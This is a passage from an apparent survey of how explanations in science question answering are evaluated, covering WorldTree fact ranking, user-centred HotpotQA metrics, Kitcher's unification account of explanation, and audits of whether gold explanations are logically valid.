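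A question from that competition, about why the Sun appears to move across the sky every day, illustrates the objection. The answer is that Earth rotates on its axis. Two of the facts with the top rating of 6 are that this rotation makes the Sun appear to move and that it makes objects in the sky appear to move. Both are clearly relevant, but the second adds little to the first. A system could therefore fill the top of its list with restatements of one idea and still score well.

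Peter Jansen replied on the forum that he had been struggling with the same issue. WorldTree gives one complete explanation per question but doesn't list every relevant fact, while the teachers' ratings cover many more relevant facts but don't show which ones make a complete explanation. He knew of no dataset that did both, and hoped that a system good enough at finding relevant facts would usually find those needed for a complete explanation.

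### Judging whole explanations

Jansen and colleagues also tested systems that return a short explanation instead of ranking every fact in the store. They scored each explanation for relevance and completeness. Relevance is the share of its facts that the teachers rated above 0, and completeness is the share of the gold facts it contains. These correspond to precision and recall, and their F1 score is twice their product divided by their sum. The formula printed in the paper omits the factor of 2, but the reported scores include it.

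They added a stricter, yes-or-no version of completeness, in which an explanation passes only if it contains every gold fact that the teachers rated important or core. Both versions still depend on the gold explanation. One question, for instance, asks what will most likely occur when trees are cleared from the land, and the answer is soil erosion.

| Gold explanation | TFR-BERT's explanation |
|---|---|
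| A tree is a kind of plant | Soil erosion is when wind or water moves soil |
| Roots are part of a plant | Tree roots decrease soil erosion |
| Plant roots inhibit soil erosion | As deforestation increases, soil erosion increases |
| Removing an inhibitor of a process causes the process to happen | People have cut down the trees in a deforested area |
| | To clear a forest is to cut down its trees |

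Both explanations are based on the idea that roots hold soil in place. TFR-BERT's also defines soil erosion, which the gold one doesn't. But the two explanations have no fact in common, so the completeness of TFR-BERT's explanation is 0.

To find out how often this happened, Jansen and colleagues judged the explanations that three systems gave for 50 questions. The systems were T5, a language model that writes out the facts as text; TFR-BERT, which returned its eight highest-ranked facts; and a third system that filled in schemas, which are templates for groups of related facts. All three returned about eight facts on average. The researchers counted an explanation as complete if its facts led from the question to the answer without a significant gap.

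| System | Relevance, automatic | Relevance, manual | Complete, automatic | Complete, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFR-BERT | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| T5 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Schemas | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.44 |

For every system, at least twice as many explanations were complete by manual judgement as by the automatic score. The schema system gave complete explanations twice as often as T5 by the automatic score, but equally often by manual judgement. On relevance, it ranked first by the automatic score and last by manual judgement.

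The size of the correction is less certain than its direction. With 50 questions, a result of 0.44 has a standard error of about 0.07, so T5 and the schema system could really differ. One of the paper's authors made the initial judgements, which could have introduced some bias, although a science teacher agreed with 89% of the completeness judgements.

Part of the gap in relevance comes from the shortlists. The systems returned 327 facts that no teacher had rated, about two per explanation, and the automatic score gave no credit for them. The shortlists came from BERT and RoBERTa, so a system that works differently is more likely to return unrated facts. T5 gained the most from manual rating.

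The judges accepted some untidy explanations. In one example, the question is which of several things generates waves that can travel through a vacuum, and the answer is a light bulb. The schema system returned the gold facts that a light bulb generates visible light and that light is a kind of wave. It left out the gold fact that light can travel through a vacuum, but included the fact that light travels fastest through one, which serves the same purpose. It also added the irrelevant fact that a light bulb is part of a lamp. The judges still considered the explanation complete because it contained the necessary facts.

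The automatic scores can also be too high, particularly for long explanations. When Jansen and colleagues pooled the facts from all three systems, the explanations averaged 30 facts, and few people would prefer a list that long to one of eight. Yet on the full evaluation, pooling raised completeness from 0.59 for TFR-BERT alone to 0.77, and F1 from 0.66 to 0.71.

One possible remedy is to collect several gold explanations for each question, as R4C did for HotpotQA. Jansen and colleagues doubt that this would work for WorldTree, because the number of acceptable combinations grows quickly with the number of facts. They consider manual judgement more accurate for now, though it takes much more time and money. Rating more individual facts would only partly help, since the teachers found it hard to tell whether a fact was relevant without seeing the rest of the explanation.

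### What helps people who use HotpotQA systems

HotpotQA's explanations are much shorter than WorldTree's, so there are fewer ways to assemble a good one. An explanation can still get a high score and be no use to the reader. *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2020) describes a system that answered correctly but gave one gold sentence and one unrelated sentence as its explanation. It left out the other gold sentence, which contained the answer. The joint F1, which combines the answer and explanation scores, was 0.5, although a reader could not have used the explanation to check the answer.

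The opposite error occurs when a system answers incorrectly but cites the sentences that led to its answer. A reader could use these sentences to spot the mistake, but the system may score 0 for both answer and explanation because the gold explanation covers only the correct answer.

Schuff and colleagues proposed two scores that don't need a gold explanation. For the first, called FARM, they remove up to $k$ of the sentences that a system cites and run it again. They then do the same with sentences it did not cite. If $c_{\text{rel}}(k)$ and $c_{\text{irr}}(k)$ are the shares of answers that change in each case, the score is:

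$$\text{FARM}(k) = \frac{c_{\text{rel}}(k)}{1 + c_{\text{irr}}(k)}$$

It is high when the answers depend on the cited sentences and not on the others. The second score, LocA, is based on whether the answer appears in a cited sentence. With $A$ answers in total, of which $I$ are inside the cited sentences and $O$ are in other sentences:

$$\text{LocA} = \frac{I}{A + O}$$

They compared an existing system with two modified versions. The first version, "select and forget", chooses supporting sentences and discards the rest of the text before answering. The second was trained with a penalty for mismatches between answer and explanation. They divided 40 people among four conditions, one for each system and one for the gold answers and explanations. Each person read the same 25 questions with the answers and explanations from their condition, and judged whether each answer was correct.

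| System | Joint F1 | FARM(4) | LocA | Correct judgements by users | Wrong answers that users accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 52.5 | 66.2 | 60.5 | (baseline) | (baseline) |
| Select and forget | 50.7 | 75.5 | 70.6 | +9.2% | −9.3% |
| Mismatch penalty | 49.7 | 73.3 | 67.9 | +10.8% | −6.4% |

Joint F1 ranked the three systems in the reverse order of how well people could judge their answers. The FARM(4) and LocA rankings matched the order of how rarely people accepted a wrong answer, which is a serious error in medicine, for example.

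This is good evidence that an explanation with a higher F1 isn't always more useful, but weaker evidence for the new scores. Three systems can be ordered in only six ways, so a score has a one-in-six chance of matching a given order by luck, and Schuff and colleagues compared many scores with many measures of user behavior. Recall of the gold sentences, a conventional score, also matched the order for correct judgements. People also underestimated the select-and-forget system's accuracy by 6.4% on average.

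Bad explanations can also score well on metrics that don't use a gold explanation. If a system cited every sentence in the text, its answer would never be in an uncited sentence, so LocA would not penalize it, but the reader would have to search the whole text for the evidence.

### Language models as judges

Expert judgement is expensive, so researchers have begun to use language models to grade explanations. Studies in neighboring fields have found only limited agreement between the models' grades and people's. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning* (2025) compared language models' and people's ratings of explanations of a machine-learning system's predictions. The language models rated predictions with an explanation above those without one, but on most measures their ratings differed significantly from people's. The study recommends using language models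 to supplement human judges.

The task in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026) is closer to HotpotQA's, because the explanations are extracts from a text. Language models judged whether extracts from European Court of Human Rights cases were sufficient to explain a predicted outcome, and whether they supported it. When the models were shown examples of a legal expert's comments, their agreement with that expert on sufficiency had a kappa mostly between 0.2 and 0.4. These estimates are unreliable, since there were only 30 documents, and the models often disagreed with one another. The judges included Gemma, Llama and Mixtral models, and stronger models might do better.

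A judge can pass a poor explanation or fail a good one, and the way researchers combine several judges affects which error is more common. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) covers explanations of circuits, the parts of a neural network that carry out a particular task. Two language models graded each explanation, and the lower grade counted. Taking the lower grade makes it harder for a persuasive but incomplete explanation to pass, though a good explanation fails if either judge misunderstands it.

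On one criterion, whether the plan for testing an explanation was sound, the kappa between the language models and the human annotators was 0.48. The humans also agreed less with each other on this criterion, and the researchers left it out of their official score. Similarly, if two experienced teachers often disagree about whether a fact in WorldTree is important, a language model's disagreement with one of them doesn't show that the model is wrong.

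## Recurring argument patterns in WorldTree

Average precision and F1 score one explanation at a time. Researchers can also compare WorldTree's explanations with each other, because annotators built them all from the same store of facts. If the same general facts recur, a system might learn from old explanations how to build new ones. Some philosophers also hold that explaining many things with the same few patterns is what makes an argument explanatory.

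### How often facts recur

Xie and colleagues counted how many explanations each fact appears in. The most common fact, "an animal is a kind of organism", appears in 179, or about 3.5% of the corpus. Facts that matter within one topic, such as that a planet's gravity does not change the mass of an object on it, fall in the middle of the range. Many facts appear only once, including both general science ("chromosomes contain thousands of genes") and very specific facts ("fiberglass is made of glass and plastic"). In the 2018 version, Jansen and colleagues found that 1,535 of the 3,686 facts in use appeared more than once and 531 appeared at least five times.

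Xie and colleagues describe this distribution as an instance of Zipf's law, best known from word frequencies. In the law's simplest form, the tenth most common item occurs a tenth as often as the most common one, and the hundredth a hundredth as often. WorldTree's counts must fall more slowly, because the simple form would give fewer than 9,000 uses even if every fact were used at least once, while 5,114 explanations averaging 5.6 facts each contain about 28,600. The shape is still similar, with a few very common facts and a long tail of rare ones.

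The comparison with words is also a reason for caution. Function words such as "the" are the most common words in English, but they don't carry the most information. A fact may likewise appear in many explanations because it is a convenient connector.

The store of facts grew more slowly than the corpus, which is better evidence that knowledge recurs. Together, the 1,680 explanations from 2018 used about 2.2 different facts per explanation. The roughly 3,400 explanations that followed added about 4,050 facts, or 1.2 per explanation. Xie and colleagues extrapolated this trend and estimated that 14,000 to 25,000 facts would cover the school exams, and that the store would reach that size after 40,000 to 300,000 questions. The ranges are wide because several curves fit the data equally well. The estimate also assumes that future questions will vary only as much as existing ones do. Even a small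 variation can require a new fact. For example, if a question mentions an orchid instead of an oak, its explanation needs the fact that an orchid is a kind of plant.

### How researchers extracted patterns

If whole groups of facts recur across explanations, a system could store them as templates and fill them in, but if only single facts recur, it needs a general method for connecting one fact to another. Jansen and colleagues looked for recurring groups in the 2018 corpus and found that the average question's explanation shared at least one fact with the explanations of 17 other questions, at least two facts with nine, and at least three with five. They estimated that to handle 80% of questions, a method would need a corpus of about 500 explanations if it relied on only one shared fact, about 2,500 if it relied on two, and at least 20,000 if it relied on three or more.

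In *A Study of Automatically Acquiring Explanatory Inference Patterns from Corpora of Explanations* (2017), Jansen reported that unseen explanations could in principle be rebuilt by merging and adapting patterns from other explanations. This shows that the necessary pieces exist elsewhere in the corpus, but not that a system could pick out the right ones without a gold explanation as a target.

Thiem and Jansen (2019), in *Extracting Common Inference Patterns from Semi-Structured Explanations*, built a tool for collecting the patterns and extracted 67 of them from questions about matter. The user of the tool combined many explanation graphs on one topic and then cut out the groups of linked facts that kept recurring. According to Xie and colleagues, this took about two hours per question, which was far too slow for the whole corpus. They replaced it with a series of quick yes-or-no judgements:

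1. A program collects the central facts of each training explanation as a set of seeds. The annotator merges sets that are nearly the same and gives each one a theme, such as measuring speed.
2. The program finds every training explanation that contains one of the seeds and lists all its facts as candidates.
3. The annotator decides whether each candidate is relevant to the theme, and labels its role.
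4. The relevant facts become the new seeds, and the search starts again. A few rounds were usually enough.

Xie and colleagues made 344 patterns from 2,582 training explanations. Each pattern took 10 to 15 minutes, so the whole set would have taken between 57 and 86 hours. The program found facts that occurred together, but a person chose the themes and decided what belonged in each pattern.

The annotator also marked which facts in the pattern stay the same across questions and which ones change. For each fact that changes, the annotator added example replacements. If "a turtle is a kind of reptile" comes with "a gecko is a kind of reptile" and "an alligator is a kind of reptile", a program can infer that the animal can change but the word "reptile" has to stay.

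### The change-of-state pattern

Each slot in a finished pattern takes one fact from a particular table, and each constraint requires two facts to share a word in specified columns. The average pattern has 11 slots and 26 constraints. The pattern for changes of state is among the largest, with 38 slots and 76 constraints.

One WorldTree question that fits the pattern asks what happens as a sample of water turns to ice. The answer is that the arrangement of the molecules changes. The table shows some of the slots that Xie and colleagues give for this pattern and the facts from the gold explanation that fill them.

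| Fact for this question | Other facts that could fill the slot |
|---|---|
| A phase change is when a substance changes from one state of matter into another | (none) |
| Phase changes change the arrangement of molecules | (none) |
| Water is a kind of substance | (none) |
| At room temperature, water is a liquid | Milk is also a liquid; hydrogen is a gas |
| Liquid is a kind of state of matter | Solid, gas or plasma is a kind of state of matter |

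Water is a liquid at room temperature, and ice is a solid. Liquid and solid are both states of matter, so water that turns to ice goes through a phase change. The answer is that phase changes alter the arrangement of molecules.

The gold explanation fits the table well but not perfectly. Two of its eight facts, that liquid is a state of matter and that solid is a state of matter, belong in the table's last slot, which holds only one fact. "Ice is a kind of solid" is not among the printed examples, although another slot contains a nearly equivalent fact, that water in the solid state is called ice. The eighth fact, "to turn means to change", is included only because of the question's wording.

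The constraints prevent incompatible facts from being combined. One slot holds the particular change, such as melting, boiling or freezing, and another holds a state of water together with its name. Melting can go with the fact that solid water is called ice, since melting starts from a solid, but freezing can't go with the fact that water in the gas state is called steam, since freezing turns a liquid into a solid. The constraints also limit semantic drift from one change to another, such as from freezing to melting, because only one change can fill the slot.

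With boiling in that slot, the pattern helps explain the answer to a different question, that water becomes vapor as the kinetic energy of its molecules increases. The printed slots supply four of the seven facts in the gold explanation for that question, and three of the five for the question about why water molecules slow down as water starts to freeze. In both cases, they lack the fact that connects temperature with the motion of molecules, so a system would have to take it from another pattern.

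No single explanation needs anything close to 38 facts. The pattern collects related facts about a topic, and a system can select the ones it needs for a particular explanation. Unlike the philosophical notion it resembles, the pattern doesn't specify which facts are the premises or what follows from them.

### Kitcher's account of explanation as unification

In the 1970s, the philosopher Michael Friedman proposed that science explains by unifying, that is, by showing that many apparently unrelated phenomena are cases of the same regularity. Newton's law of gravitation is the standard example, since it covers both planetary orbits and falling objects on Earth. Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification* (1981), developed this view as an alternative to Hempel and Oppenheim's, and returned to it in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989).

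Kitcher's unit of explanation is the argument pattern. It starts with schematic sentences, in which letters replace some of the words. *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language* (Valentino and Freitas, 2022) gives the example "Organisms homozygous for the sickling allele develop sickle-cell anemia." (An organism is homozygous for an allele, or version of a gene, if it inherited that version from both parents.) The schematic version is "Organisms homozygous for *A* develop *P*." Filling instructions then restrict what can replace the letters. Here, *A* must be replaced by the name of an allele and *P* by the name of a trait. Finally, a classification states which sentences are premises and which follow from them.

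A WorldTree question about an example of a force producing heat can serve as an illustration. The answer is two sticks getting warm when rubbed together. The gold explanation can be rewritten as an argument pattern:

1. *X* and *Y* are objects.
2. The surfaces of *X* and *Y* move against each other.
3. When the surfaces of two objects move against each other, friction occurs.
4. Friction causes the temperature of an object to increase.
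5. The temperature of *X* and *Y* increases.

The filling instruction is to replace *X* and *Y* with the names of two solid objects. In the classification, sentences 1 to 4 are premises and sentence 5 follows from them. The same pattern covers rubbing cold hands together, striking a match on its box, and pressing a brake pad against a wheel.

According to Kitcher, a derivation explains its conclusion if it follows a pattern from the set that best unifies what people accept as true. The best set yields the most conclusions from the fewest patterns, so whether an argument explains its conclusion depends on how it compares with the alternatives across a whole body of knowledge. Valentino and Freitas point out that, on Kitcher's account, a Newtonian derivation of a planet's motion is no longer the valid explanation, because general relativity covers more phenomena.

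Counting patterns and conclusions is not enough, however. Consider a pattern with one schematic sentence, *S*, that serves as both premise and conclusion, and the instruction to replace *S* with any true sentence. This single pattern yields every truth, so nothing could score better on these counts, yet it only repeats what it was supposed to explain. Kitcher therefore requires patterns to be stringent, which means that their wording, filling instructions and structure make them hard to fill. Any true sentence fits the trivial pattern, but the friction pattern can't account for a rock that warms up in the sun, because nothing rubs against the rock.

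Valentino and Freitas's summary of Kitcher lists unifying power and simplicity as the criteria for choosing between theories, but omits stringency. This matters for WorldTree because counting how often facts recur measures only how widely they apply, while stringency concerns what they rule out. The 344 patterns from 2020 vary considerably in stringency. One, on the definition of moons, has six slots and a single constraint, so little besides the annotator's choice of facts connects the slots.

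### Signs of unification in the corpus

Valentino and Freitas looked for unification in 2,206 WorldTree explanations. After excluding lexical glue and background facts, they first counted how often each central fact recurs. These are some of the most common central facts.

| Central fact | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Boiling or evaporation means that a liquid substance becomes a gas as it gains heat energy | 33 |
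| An adaptation or ability has a positive impact on a living thing's survival, health or ability to reproduce | 24 |
| Inheriting is when a characteristic passes from parent to offspring through genetics | 23 |
| Melting means that a solid substance becomes a liquid as it gains heat energy | 21 |
| If an object is made of a material, it has the properties of that material | 20 |
| Chemical reactions cause new substances to form | 15 |

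Most of these facts are about general things, such as a substance, an object or a living thing. Valentino and Freitas suggest that the facts act like Kitcher's schematic sentences, with general nouns in place of his letters. "Substance" can stand for water or iron, much as *A* can stand for any allele.

They then compared the wording of each central fact with that of the questions it helps to explain. They expected the more abstract facts to share fewer words with the questions and to apply to more of them. As expected, the most reused facts tended to have the lowest average similarity to their questions.

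For the last part of the analysis, a program paired facts that share words. When it paired a grounding fact with a central one, the most common combination was an "is a kind of" fact with a fact about what something does (209 times), followed by an "is a kind of" fact with an if/then rule (202 times). For example, "Earth is a kind of planet" is paired with "a planet rotating causes cycles of day and night on that planet". Chains of two "is a kind of" facts were even more common, at 524. One of them links human to animal and animal to organism. Valentino and Freitas use the term "abstraction" for this step from the particular to the general, and argue that it is how unification works in ordinary language.

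### How much of the unification the annotators built in

Valentino and Freitas conclude that patterns of unification emerge in such corpora "even if not intentionally modelled". The journal version of their paper, *On the Nature of Explanation* (2024), keeps this conclusion but softens another, from saying that an explanation "must" cite causes to saying that it "typically" does.

WorldTree is poorly suited to showing that explanation patterns emerged unplanned. Reuse was one of three design goals in 2018, and Jansen and colleagues said they wanted it partly to help identify common explanation patterns. The 2020 instructions required annotators to try to reuse existing facts before writing new ones. The authoring tool showed them earlier explanations with similar content, and they worked through the questions in blocks on similar topics. Valentino and Freitas themselves describe the corpus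 as having a "reuse-oriented design".

The best defense is that an instruction to reuse facts can't make a fact relevant. Annotators had the same instruction when they wrote about fiberglass, yet the fiberglass fact appears only once. Without the instruction, they would probably have worded the boiling fact a dozen different ways, making its recurrence harder to see but no less real. This defense seems right within its limits. The instruction explains why identical sentences recur, but the subject matter has to explain why some sentences suit many more questions than others.

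But part of that subject matter is the school curriculum. Exams in 12 states test many of the same topics, and Jansen and colleagues note that the corpus often contains several variations of one question. The boiling fact may appear in 33 explanations because examiners often ask about boiling. In Kitcher's account, credit comes from reaching many different conclusions, so 33 versions of one conclusion would count for very little.

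The comparison of wording does not settle this. Valentino and Freitas take it to show that the most reused facts explain clusters of less similar questions, but they measured how similar each fact is to its questions, not how similar the questions are to each other. Suppose one question asks what happens to a puddle on a sunny day, and another asks what happens to a wet pavement on a hot day. The questions are almost the same, but neither shares an important word with the fact about evaporation. That fact would have low similarity to both without unifying anything.

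One would also expect a low similarity from the way general sentences are written. A sentence about matter and substances shares few words with any question about puddles, whether or not it explains them, while a fact written for a single question, such as the one about air compressing in front of a meteor, tends to repeat that question's words. Valentino and Freitas could reply that Kitcher's schematic sentences require exactly this generality, and that an annotator would have no use for a general sentence that explained nothing. The result does then support the modest claim that the facts annotators reuse most are general. A direct test of unification would measure how much the questions that share a fact differ from one another.

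The most reused fact in the corpus, "An animal is a kind of organism", classifies animals but explains nothing about them. One of the main criticisms of the unificationist view that Petkov lists in *Explanatory unification and conceptualization* is that unification by itself may not separate explaining from ordering or classifying. The pattern "*X* is a kind of *Y*, *Y* is a kind of *Z*, so *X* is a kind of *Z*" would yield an enormous number of conclusions, because almost any noun can go into it.

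Valentino and Freitas have a good answer to this, because they counted central facts separately. In their analysis, the animal fact is a grounding fact, which connects a rabbit or a fish in the question with a general statement about organisms. In Kitcher's terms, it helps show that the filling instructions allow "rabbit" in that place. It can be the most common fact in the corpus without providing the explanation. Their answer is less complete for the central facts, since several of the most common ones, including those for boiling and melting, are definitions.

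The grounding-to-central chains result partly from how the labels are defined. Grounding facts connect specific cases to general principles by definition, and "is a kind of" is the most natural way to do that. But Jansen and colleagues introduced the labels after noticing these roles in a preliminary analysis, so the labels describe roles that were already in the explanations.

The program also paired facts rather loosely. One of the most common pairs joins "metal is a kind of material" to "metal is a thermal energy conductor". The two share the word "metal", and the pair counts as a chain even though nothing has been abstracted, since the second fact is about metal itself and not about materials in general.

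### Ranking facts by their use in similar explanations

Patterns can be useful to a system even if the annotators helped create them. *Unification-based Reconstruction of Multi-hop Explanations for Science Questions* (Valentino, Thayaparan and Freitas, 2020) uses them to rank all the facts in the store. The method gives each fact two scores. The relevance score measures how closely the fact's wording matches the question and answer. The unification score depends on how often the fact appears in the gold explanations of similar training questions.

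For a question-and-answer pair $h$ and a fact $f$, the unification score is:

$$us(h, f) = \sum_{z \,\in\, N(h)} sim(h, z) \times in(f, E_z)$$

Here $N(h)$ is the set of training questions most similar to $h$, of which the best version used 100. $E_z$ is the gold explanation for question $z$, and $in(f, E_z)$ is 1 if that explanation contains the fact and 0 if it doesn't. The final score is a weighted sum of the two:

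$$e(h, f) = 0.83 \times rs(h, f) + 0.17 \times us(h, f)$$

For example, suppose the question about a force that produces heat has only three similar training questions. One asks which force produces energy as heat (similarity 0.6), one asks what kinds of energy come from rubbing sandpaper on wood (0.5), and one asks which force makes a dropped ball fall (0.3). The similarities and relevance scores in this example are invented.

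| Fact | Relevance | Appears in explanations for | Unification | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction causes the temperature of an object to increase | 0.05 | heat, sandpaper | 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 | 0.23 |
| A hot plate is a source of heat | 0.20 | (none) | 0 | 0.17 |
| Gravity is a force that pulls objects down | 0.10 | falling ball | 0.3 | 0.13 |

The friction fact ranks last on relevance alone because it shares almost no words with the question about two sticks getting warm. The unification score moves it to the top. The score raises the gravity fact only slightly, because the question about the ball is less similar to the one about the sticks.

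In the experiment, the relevance score alone ranked the friction fact 1,472nd, and adding the unification score raised it to 21st. For a question about why a bounced ball comes down, a fact about gravity rose from 36th to second. The table below gives mean average precision for the best version of the method on the 2018 corpus.

| Ranking by | Test questions | Development questions | Complex inference facts | Facts that share no words with the question or answer |
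|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.430 | 0.461 | 0.248 | 0.071 |
| Unification | 0.229 | 0.219 | 0.209 | 0.131 |
| Both | 0.508 | 0.545 | 0.368 | 0.112 |

The last two columns are for the development questions. The unification score performs poorly alone but adds a good deal to the relevance score, most of all for facts about causes, processes and if/then rules. As explanations get longer, the unification score becomes more useful and the relevance score less useful. For facts that share no words with the question or answer, the unification score does slightly better alone than in combination, although every method performs poorly on them.

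The combined method came fairly close to the winner of the 2019 competition, which scored 0.563 with a trained language model. Valentino and colleagues estimated that the winning system needed about 10 hours on a graphics processor for all the test questions, while their combined method needed about 30 seconds without one.

These results are good evidence that similar questions in WorldTree have similar gold explanations, but weaker evidence for unification in Kitcher's sense, which concerns seemingly unrelated phenomena. The method weights each training question by its similarity to the new question, so the least similar questions add the least to a fact's score. Valentino and colleagues compare it to case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by adapting the solutions to old ones. The method also benefits from the annotators' habits, because people with the same instructions and search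 tool wrote both the training and test explanations.

Valentino and colleagues also tested whether the retrieved facts help BERT choose an answer. For each answer option, they retrieved the top-ranked facts and gave them to BERT along with the question and the option. BERT then picked the option it rated most likely to be correct.

| What BERT received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question and option only | 41.8% |
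| Plus three facts, ranked by relevance | 49.4% |
| Plus three facts, ranked by both scores | 51.6% |
| Plus ten facts, ranked by relevance | 31.8% |
| Plus ten facts, ranked by both scores | 45.1% |

Most of the improvement came from having relevant facts at all. The unification score added about two percentage points with three facts and much more with ten. BERT did worse with ten facts ranked by relevance alone than with no facts, presumably because so many of the ten were off topic.

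Ranking has sometimes done better than templates. In the 2021 comparison by Jansen, Smith and colleagues, the system that filled in schemas gave fewer complete explanations than TFR-BERT, which returned its highest-ranked facts.

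## Whether gold explanations are logically valid

A system that ranks every gold fact at the top may still not have a proof of the answer, because the gold facts may not prove it. An explanation is logically valid if its facts and any background given in the question are enough to entail the answer, meaning that the answer must be true if they are. Validity doesn't depend on whether the facts are true. For example, "All birds can swim, a sparrow is a bird, so a sparrow can swim" is valid although its first premise is false. Every statement in "Some birds can fly, a sparrow is a bird, so a sparrow can fly" is true, but the argument is invalid.

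### An audit of three datasets

Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021), in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, checked gold explanations from WorldTree, e-SNLI and QASC. QASC is a set of multiple-choice science questions in which each explanation consists of two facts from a large collection of sentences. They call their procedure explanation entailment verification, and it has three steps:

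1. The annotator turns the item into a list of premises and a conclusion. For a multiple-choice question, the conclusion is the question with the correct answer filled in.
2. The annotator writes the premises and the conclusion as formulas of first-order logic, which has symbols for "all", "some", "and", "or", "not" and "if … then".
3. The annotator decides whether the premises entail the conclusion, and puts the explanation into one of five classes.

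| Class | WorldTree | QASC | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, every premise needed | 12.2% | 17.6% | 31.4% |
| Valid, some premises redundant | 26.5% | 7.8% | 31.4% |
| Invalid, but a plausible extra premise would repair it | 38.8% | 21.6% | 17.6% |
| Invalid because of a logical error | 6.1% | 17.6% | 9.8% |
| Invalid, no discernible argument | 16.3% | 35.3% | 9.8% |
| **All valid explanations** | 38.8% | 25.5% | 62.7% |

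On average across the three datasets, 58% of the explanations were invalid. Most e-SNLI explanations were valid, but half of the valid ones had redundant premises, often because the explanation repeated the conclusion. For example, the explanation for one item about people bandaging an injured head is that people are bandaging an injured head wound, which is valid but doesn't explain anything.

One of QASC's logically invalid explanations is for a question about which group of animals chordates belong to. The gold answer is vertebrates, and the explanation is that chordates and vertebrates both have a closed circulatory system. This does not follow, because two groups can share a property without one belonging to the other. The gold answer is also wrong, since vertebrates are a subgroup of chordates.

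Valentino and colleagues describe samples of 100 explanations per dataset, but their percentages fit totals of 49, 51 and 51 (19 out of 49 is 38.78%, for example). With about 50 explanations, the margin of error for WorldTree is around 14 percentage points, so the finding that most of its explanations are invalid (61%) is less certain than the same finding for QASC (75%). The two annotators agreed on the class of 70% to 75% of the items they both judged.

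They also found that 27% of the sampled WorldTree questions and 49% of the sampled QASC questions had more than one plausible answer and an explanation that gave no reason to prefer the gold one.

### The missing premise in an explanation about bean plants

One WorldTree question asks which trait of bean plants is not affected by changes in the environment. The options are leaf color, seed type, bean production and plant height, and the correct answer is seed type. The gold explanation has six facts:

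1. A plant's seed type is an inherited characteristic.
2. Inherited characteristics are the opposite of learned or acquired ones.
3. An organism's environment affects its acquired characteristics.
4. A plant is a kind of organism.
5. A bean plant is a kind of plant.
6. "Trait" means the same as "characteristic".

Valentino and colleagues formalize this in full. In a simplified version, let $s$ be the seed type of a bean plant, $v$ the plant's environment and $c$ a change in that environment. The conclusion to prove is $\neg\text{Affects}(c, s)$, that the change does not affect the seed type. Facts 1, 2 and 5 establish that the seed type is not acquired. Fact 3 says that for any trait $w$ of the plant:

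$$\text{Acquired}(w) \rightarrow \text{Affects}(v, w)$$

This formula is no help with seed type, because it leaves open what happens to traits that are not acquired. The argument needs the implication to run the other way, so that the environment affects only acquired traits:

$$\text{Affects}(v, w) \rightarrow \text{Acquired}(w)$$

Now it follows that the environment does not affect the seed type. But the question is about a change in the environment, and none of the six facts connects the two. The missing premise is that whatever a change in the environment affects, the environment affects:

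$$\text{Affects}(c, w) \rightarrow \text{Affects}(v, w)$$

With this premise, the conclusion follows. Valentino and colleagues read fact 3 charitably and accept its reversal, since general statements in English are often vague about the direction of an implication. They therefore class the explanation as missing a plausible premise. A stricter annotator could have classed it as a logical error, because that class includes arguments that wrongly reverse an implication.

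### eQASC: judging pairs of facts

QASC has one gold explanation per question and no examples of bad ones. *Learning to Explain* (Jhamtani and Clark, 2020) introduced eQASC, a larger dataset with both good and bad explanations. For each question, a program searched 17 million sentences for facts that shared words with the question and its correct answer, then for second facts that shared words with the first, and kept up to ten pairs. For the question of what can cause a forest fire, one pair consists of the facts that static electricity can cause sparks and that sparks can start a forest fire.

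Three crowd workers judged whether each pair was a reasonable chain of reasoning for the answer. By majority vote, they found 26% of the 98,780 chains valid, though their agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.37. A BERT model trained on their judgements ranked a valid chain first for 55% of questions, compared with 47% for the search program's ranking. The maximum possible was 76%, because the other 24% of questions had no valid chain among those retrieved.

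The 26% happens to be close to the 25.5% in the audit of QASC, but the two numbers measure different things. The audit applied formal logic to gold explanations, while the eQASC workers applied everyday judgement to pairs that a program had retrieved. Jhamtani and Clark count a chain as valid if a person would reasonably draw the conclusion from it, which can depend on the subject matter as well as the form. Their example is the form "*X* contains *Y*, and *Z* is in *X*, so *Z* is in *Y*," which is invalid in formal logic. People may accept it for cells, nuclei and proteins, because there are proteins in the nucleus, but they would reject it for smog, ozone and particulates, because the particulates are not in the ozone.

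### EntailmentBank: arranging the facts into steps

*Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) introduced EntailmentBank, which records the steps of the argument as well as the facts. Each tree starts from facts, most of them from WorldTree, and combines two or more at a time into intermediate conclusions. The last step reaches the hypothesis, the question and its answer rewritten as one statement. In a typical step, "a mirror is a kind of reflective object" and "when a light wave hits a reflective object, the light wave will be reflected" combine into a statement about light hitting a mirror.

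The dataset has 1,840 trees with 5,881 steps, an average of 3.2 per tree. Half the trees have one or two steps, and the longest has 17. Trained students wrote the trees, which took about 20 minutes per question, including review by a second person, and around 600 hours in total.

The trees record the order of the argument, which WorldTree doesn't, but their steps need not be valid in formal logic. Annotators had to write conclusions that "a person would typically infer". In one step, the facts are that a compound is made of two or more chemically combined elements and that sodium chloride is made of two chemically combined elements. The conclusion is that sodium chloride is a compound. This follows only if the first fact is read as a definition. If it only describes compounds, things that aren't compounds could also fit the description.

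Dalvi and colleagues set three tasks and trained versions of the language model T5 for them. A tree counted as perfect only if its facts, steps and intermediate conclusions all matched the gold tree.

| Task | What the model receives besides the question and answer | Perfect trees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only the gold facts | 35.3% |
| 2 | The gold facts and 15 to 20 irrelevant ones | 25.6% |
| 3 | The whole corpus of facts | 2.9% |

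Retrieval caused part of the drop in the third task, since the search step found only 66% of the gold facts. The scores are also generally too low because one set of facts can support several good trees. For example, a gold tree might combine three facts in one step where the model uses two. When people rated 50 trees from the first task, they judged 58% valid, although only about 35% matched the gold trees.

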